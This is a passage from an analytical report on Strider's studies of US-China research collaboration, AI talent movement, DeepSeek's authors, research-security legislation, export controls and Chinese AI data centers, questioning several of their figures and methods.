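Joint papers began to decline in 2019, and Strider describes the decline as modest. It presents this as a response to the first Trump administration, including the removal of Chinese military researchers from the United States. By Strider's own timeline, the State Department ordered that removal in July 2020, two months after a proclamation barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers. Neither measure can have started a decline that began in 2019. General attention to research security might have started it, and the pandemic probably contributed later. A comparison with all joint papers by American and Chinese scientists would help show whether Americans were avoiding military partners in particular or working less with China altogether.

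The October total is also hard to reconcile with one Strider produced eight months earlier. In February 2025, Khang told the commission that more than 250 American organizations had worked with at least 50 military-affiliated institutes since 2017, in more than 20,000 instances. The October count had twice as many organizations and five times as many instances, though it used the same starting year and nearly the same kinds of institute. New papers cannot explain the increase, because the October data run only to March 2025, and three more months at the average rate would add about 3,000 instances.

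Neither document explains the gap. Strider may have searched more publications, changed its matching software, or changed the unit. Khang's 20,000 is suspiciously close to the number of papers, rather than pairs of authors, in the October table. But Khang says in a footnote that one paper can contain several instances, depending on how many co-authors it has, and a change of unit would not double the number of organizations. Anyone who cites either figure should give its date and should not treat the difference between the two as growth.

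They also fit poorly with Khang's statement to the commission that an increase in collaborations with Chinese military organizations was "of particular concern". Such collaborations may be increasing worldwide, but Khang's evidence was a cumulative American total, and Strider now says that American collaboration has been falling since 2019.

Some of Khang's narrower counts are more relevant to research security in practice. Strider found more than 3,000 instances of American researchers publishing while also affiliated with a Chinese military institute, and hundreds of papers by American researchers with money from the Chinese military or other strategic Chinese funds. A university can check a second employer or funder against what the researcher has declared. The counts do not show whether these researchers had declared these ties, and many may have.

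Strider has since published versions of the study for the United Kingdom in December 2025 and for Australia and New Zealand in May 2026. It had already written in the American report that its data showed a similar pattern in all the major scientific powers, most of them US allies.

### Where AI researchers work

Strider's evidence on AI consists mainly of joint papers and Chinese policy documents. Other groups have better data on where AI researchers go.

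The most recent count comes from Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They followed each person from first degree to current employer, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

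A change that large could happen even if no researchers moved from America to China. The study also found that the share of these researchers with a Chinese first degree rose from 46% in 2022 to 57% in 2025. If nearly everyone working in China also studied there, about 59% of the Chinese-educated researchers worked in China in 2022 and about 71% in 2025. By that rough calculation, about half of China's gain came from its universities producing a larger share of the world's AI researchers, and the other half from a larger share of those graduates working at home. The second half includes both returnees and people who never left. Ma and Yang emphasize the people who stayed, and point to job openings in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

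City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a similar count by The Economist, which found that half the researchers presenting at the same conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who is best at AI. The count includes more than 25,000 authors, which is a broad definition of an elite, and it probably misses some of the top researchers because the leading American companies don't publish much of their most important work. The conference has also grown quickly, so the number of researchers in America can rise even as the American share falls.

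Another figure from the same data seems to contradict the first. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States working on AI in 2025, only one "made the opposite journey". Given the headline, this most naturally means 30 people from China working in America for every American working in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) paraphrases it as one researcher moving from the United States to China, which could also describe a Chinese scientist going home.

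If the one in the 30-to-1 ratio is an American, the ratio shows that China attracts very few American researchers, despite its new visa for scientists and generous grants. In that case it doesn't count returnees, the people Strider mostly writes about, so it doesn't mean that only one Chinese researcher returns for every 30 who stay.

American AI still relies heavily on Chinese researchers. Among AI researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found "enduring American strength in AI, built on Chinese talent". This may not last. According to IANS, experts warn that the data may not yet reflect recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, because many of the researchers counted decided to come to America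 years ago.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Khang cited a claim by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, that the company's core team came entirely from Chinese universities. Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested a similar claim in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public research catalog that records the institutions listed on each person's publications. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

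In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart extended the work to seven papers and 356 authors in an update for the Hoover Institution. The result barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The first of these findings counts against the view that China's AI depends on recruiting from abroad, because by this measure more than half the people behind its best-known AI company never needed to leave China.

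The second finding is much weaker evidence of an American retention problem than Johnston and Zegart take it to be. Everyone in the sample worked on a paper for a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of them ended up in China. A Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google could not appear in the data. Strider's list of Los Alamos returnees has the same flaw.

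OpenAlex also appears to have mixed up people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company among the current employers of some DeepSeek authors. They also put Wenfeng Liang, who has the same name as DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, though the founder is not publicly known to have had an American career. Such errors would give some people foreign experience they never had, and so understate the share who stayed in China. Gaps in the catalog would have the opposite effect, since someone who took a master's degree in America without publishing would seem never to have left China.

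Mixed-up names could also affect another finding. In the update, the 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. That would support a version of Strider's argument, in which a minority with foreign training contributes more than its numbers suggest. This may well be right, because people who get posts at American universities tend to be good. But a profile that merges two or three people will have more institutions and citations than a profile of one person, so some of the pattern could come from errors in the catalog.

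Liang claimed that the company's core team trained in China. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese records, but that doesn't prove the claim wrong. The company may define its core team differently, some of the 31 may have no usable record, and a graduate of a Chinese university who spent a year abroad as a visitor would still fit the claim. Checking the 31 CVs by hand would probably settle the question.

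## How the findings enter US policy debates

Strider's findings appear in congressional testimony, a House investigation and considerable press coverage. Their effect on legislation is much harder to show. The main US rules on talent programs predate Strider's best-known reports, so those reports can't have prompted them.

### Research security

In 2019 the Energy Department barred its employees and laboratory contractors from joining talent programs run by China and other countries it considered a risk. According to Strider, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, issued in January 2021, requires people who receive federal research money to disclose foreign affiliations, foreign funding and participation in talent programs, and their institutions to monitor foreign travel and train staff in research security.

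The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 goes beyond disclosure and bars people in "malign" foreign talent programs from federally funded research. Broadly, a program is malign if a country of concern offers benefits in return for acts such as passing on intellectual property without permission, recruiting others or concealing the arrangement. In March 2025 the House passed the US Research Protection Act, which would widen the definition to cover indirect compensation.

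Strider published its Los Alamos study the month after the CHIPS Act became law. In October 2022, eleven House Republicans asked the Energy Department and the White House science office how they would take the study into account when writing the new rules, and whether the study would speed up that work. It may have added some urgency, though nothing public shows that it changed the rules. The lawmakers wrote that the study showed China's success at stealing American research, although Strider had said it was not alleging anything illegal.

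*Containment Breach*, a December 2025 investigation of the Energy Department by the House Select Committee on China, correctly cites Strider for the number of returnees and for the 59 who joined the Thousand Talents Program. A few paragraphs later, it says that a Chinese media outlet "openly celebrated" the recruitment of more than 160 Los Alamos scientists to support nuclear and weapons development. The 2017 newspaper article it refers to gave no such number. The report combines the article's claims with Strider's later count, and so wrongly describes all the returnees as weapons recruits.

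The committee drew its main evidence from a commercial database of publications rather than from Strider. It found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About half involved what it calls China's defense research and industrial base, a broader category than Strider's PLA-affiliated institutes. It credits two other analysts for help with the data.

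The same committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had already published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a study of Pentagon-funded research, in September 2025. The study found about 1,400 papers with Chinese partners, just over half of them tied to China's defense base. None of its 305 endnotes cites Strider. The study introduced the SAFE Research Act, the most far-reaching of the recent bills, a month before Strider published its count of 100,000 instances of collaboration. The company may have briefed lawmakers privately, but the published case for the bill does not depend on Strider's work.

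The SAFE Research Act would bar federal agencies from funding any science project whose leader had collaborated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years. It would also bar the Pentagon from funding any university that had an active partnership with one. Applicants would have to disclose five years of collaborations, travel, gifts and funding. Agency heads could grant waivers case by case.

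In February 2025, Khang had made a less severe request, asking Congress to require all national laboratories, research institutes and universities to disclose their collaborations with Chinese military-affiliated bodies, whether or not federal money was involved. Publicly traded companies would have to disclose similar research and procurement ties. Khang also wanted a review of nonprofits funded mainly by adversarial governments, and a ban on Chinese companies raising money in US stock markets if their leaders hold posts in United Front organizations.

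The ban would presumably apply to BOSS Zhipin, the hiring platform that raised $912 million on the NASDAQ in 2021, because its chief executive chairs a United Front committee. Khang justifies the ban by saying that such committees "actively direct" companies to recruit American talent, but this claim has the least evidence of any in Khang's account.

The case for the disclosure proposal is stronger. Current rules focus on federally funded work, and a university may not know that a professor has a second post or a grant in China. But a list of joint papers would add little, since Strider found them in public records. Disclosure would be most useful before publication, when a university could still ask what a project involves and who is paying for it.

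Strider's October 2025 study goes further than Khang and urges American institutions to stop all science and engineering research with PLA-affiliated institutes, as a best practice rather than a law. This would end medical research with the PLA General Hospital as well as joint work on hypersonic vehicles. Ending the hypersonics work is easy to defend, but Strider does not explain why medical research should be treated the same way.

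The House committee offers more direct evidence that open research can help a foreign military. It obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor with a long record of federally funded work. The documents credit the partnership with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons". This evidence describes a result of the partnership, which a count of co-authors cannot do, but it is not conclusive because an institution has reasons to exaggerate the value of its own partnerships.

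The Associated Press story that Strider reposted in October 2025 included replies from a professor and an investor, neither of whom spoke for universities as a group. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, said that federally funded research already has guardrails for sensitive information, that openness benefits the United States too, and that costly restrictions could drive talent away. Arnie Bellini, the investor, supported protecting secrets but warned that excessive rules could stifle progress. According to the story, joint papers fell from more than 3,500 in 2019 to nearly 2,500 in 2024, a drop of almost 30% that Strider calls modest.

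The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities asked Congress to remove the SAFE Research Act from the annual defense bill. AAU argued that the act's definitions were so broad that, in practice, institutions and their faculty would have to "terminate all engagements with numerous international universities and researchers" to keep federal funding. The two associations also complained that Congress had not carefully debated the act and that agencies were losing many of the staff who carry out research security policy, according to the American Institute of Physics.

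The universities and the House committee disagree less on that last point than they seem to. The committee found that the Energy Department does not check on grants after awarding them, even when it has attached security conditions, and has too few analysts who read Chinese. A stricter law would not fix either problem. The committee proposes a national center to do this checking for every agency, funded by a fee of 0.1% to 0.4% on research awards. That looks more useful than banning more partners, provided the center can distinguish weapons laboratories from hospitals.

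Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defense bill for fiscal year 2026. A Senate bill that sounds narrower followed on May 14, 2026. It would prohibit "certain" federally funded collaborations with certain foreign entities. CongressDocket's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) records its referral to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that day and no later action. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

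### Export controls

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a chip company in Arizona shows a Chinese engineer a controlled manufacturing process, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a license. The rule does not apply to engineers who have become American citizens or permanent residents.

The US-persons rule of October 2022 limits how Americans and permanent residents can support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment and designs are entirely foreign. A Chinese-born engineer who took American citizenship before returning to China may need a license for work that a colleague with a Chinese passport can do without one.

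US export controls do not apply to information that is already public, or to "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The practical reason is that a Chinese weapons laboratory can read a published paper whether or not one of its employees helped write it. The exemption covers only information, so sending a controlled instrument to a restricted Chinese university can still require a license.

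Many of the joint papers Strider counts probably fall under this exemption, which helps explain why it wants institutions to end the collaborations themselves. Export controls also don't cover much of the expertise in its career studies. Technical data remains controlled when an engineer memorizes it, but general skill does not need a license. Jin Xing, the automotive chip engineer, had worked in Europe and returned 12 years before the US-persons rule existed.

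Chip controls could also increase recruitment elsewhere. If Chinese companies cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment, they have more reason to hire people who know how to manage without it, and Taiwan has many of them. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally poaching high-tech workers from Taiwan. The October 2022 controls may have made the problem worse, but they did not create it, since the bureau had already set up a task force on poaching at the end of 2020. Taiwan also restricts recruitment by Chinese companies much more tightly than the United States does, so its cases include hiring that would be legal in America.

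According to Khang, Strider's analysts noticed a spike in emails from Chinese recruitment firms when LinkedIn closed its service in China in August 2023. Khang gives no figures, but recruiters who lose one way of reaching people would plausibly try another.

Strider's main contribution to the debate on chip controls concerns computing power rather than people. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) surveys China's AI data centers. Strider produced it with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in AI. Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, and SCSP's president presented the study to defense reporters in May 2025 (Defense Writers Group 2025, transcript).

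The study identifies 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were at least partly operating and 101 had only been announced. Two are abroad, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines. The 207 centers together have more than 750 exaflops of existing or planned computing capacity. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The Chinese government's target for AI computing in 2025 was 105 exaflops.

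The 750 figure includes the full planned capacity of projects that may take five to ten years to finish. It also combines calculations of different precision, because public records often do not specify which kind a center reports, and a chip can do roughly twice as many of the less precise ones. The figure is therefore not evidence that China had seven times its target in 2025. The planned buildings also need chips, which the export controls restrict.

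Strider and SCSP think the restrictions are at least partly working. They cite instructions in Chinese policy documents for data centers to combine AI chips with ordinary processors and supercomputers to "balance" demand, which they take as a sign of "a real impact". That is a reasonable reading, but a country with very fast growth in AI use might give the same instructions without any restrictions. Figures on chip deliveries, or on how long Chinese developers wait for computing time, would be better evidence.

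Strider also looked for military connections among the companies, agencies and universities behind the data centers, and the companies' direct parents. Of 856 organizations, 88 had at least one tie to the military, the defense industry or an entity under US restrictions. A tie can be as slight as registration as a supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Strider found no tie for about nine in ten organizations, which doesn't fit well with the study's description of the PLA as a "central beneficiary" of the building program. Some individual cases are stronger, such as a center in Chengdu that advertises "smart military" services, including drone development.

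Strider and SCSP recommend that the Commerce Department keep watching for companies with direct military ties that are not yet on its restricted lists. They want the United States and its allies to track Chinese data centers abroad, which could give Chinese developers a way around the chip controls. They also propose new controls on software, including limits on updates and technical support for military-linked facilities. The Chengdu center used 49 foreign software applications and 11 Chinese ones in 2023.

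The software proposal could work for specialized commercial programs that need a license key or regular support. It would do much less about free tools that anyone can download, because published code, like published papers, is largely outside export controls.

The study has very little on the movement of AI experts. It warns that Chinese actors are targeting AI specialists at American and allied organizations "all over the world", but does not estimate how many they have approached or hired. It reports that 28 of the 318 organizations directly involved in the data centers had published AI research with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Japan since 2017, and that 18 of those 28 had also published with PLA-affiliated institutes. Anyone worried about AI knowledge reaching the Chinese military through joint research could sensibly start with these 18.

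None of these controls would stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone changing jobs.

### Immigration and AI competition

Khang's last proposal was to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to stay in America. Khang wanted Congress to raise the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and to award them on merit instead of by lottery. Congress would also ease the path to permanent residence for workers in science and technology. Khang offered these as personal views, and they have received much less attention than Strider's warnings.

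Proposals to ease green card eligibility follow from Strider's evidence at least as well as the restrictions do, since retaining engineers is the surest way to retain their expertise, and American AI relies heavily on researchers from China. But easier eligibility would help Chinese scientists less than it seems, because US law generally limits each country to about 7% of employment-based green cards a year, and many Chinese applicants already wait years. Khang does not mention this limit.

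In May 2025 the State Department announced plans to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Strider lists this among the government's steps to protect research and doesn't discuss its possible drawbacks. Since most Chinese citizens with recent American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States, turning such students away broadly would mostly exclude people who would have stayed.

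Critics of research security policy argue that treating scientists with suspicion drives them to China. Their main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. It ended after critics said it stereotyped Asian American academics and failed to address espionage. Some members of Congress want to bring it back.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the program's last months. They published the results in 2023 as *Caught in the Crossfire*, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. About 72% of the scientists did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in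 science and technology.

These numbers probably overstate the risk of departures. The survey was not a random sample, worried scientists had more reason to answer it, and many people who think about leaving a country never do. Xie and colleagues used publication records to show that departures rose after the program began, but in the same years Chinese universities were offering better jobs and the pandemic was disrupting people's plans. The finding on federal grants is more worrying because scientists said they were already avoiding them. A researcher who avoids federal money also escapes many of the disclosure rules attached to it, so fear of investigation may be making foreign ties harder to see.

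Supporters of tighter rules reply, correctly, that undisclosed ties are a real problem. The House committee cites the University of Maryland, which paid $500,000 in 2024 to resolve allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign research support in grant proposals. It also cites a former West Virginia University professor who pleaded guilty in 2020 to a fraud that made it possible to take part in the Thousand Talents Program. About 80% of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions involve alleged acts that would benefit China.

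The same list of sources includes the January 2021 announcement of grant fraud charges against an MIT professor. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

A rule about undisclosed money and second jobs would have caught the West Virginia professor without putting every Chinese colleague under suspicion. The House committee goes well beyond such a rule by treating the presence of nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories as a security finding in itself. Asking what those researchers have access to is reasonable, but their number does not show how many have an undeclared tie. If they conclude they are unwelcome, Chinese recruiters will find them easier to hire.
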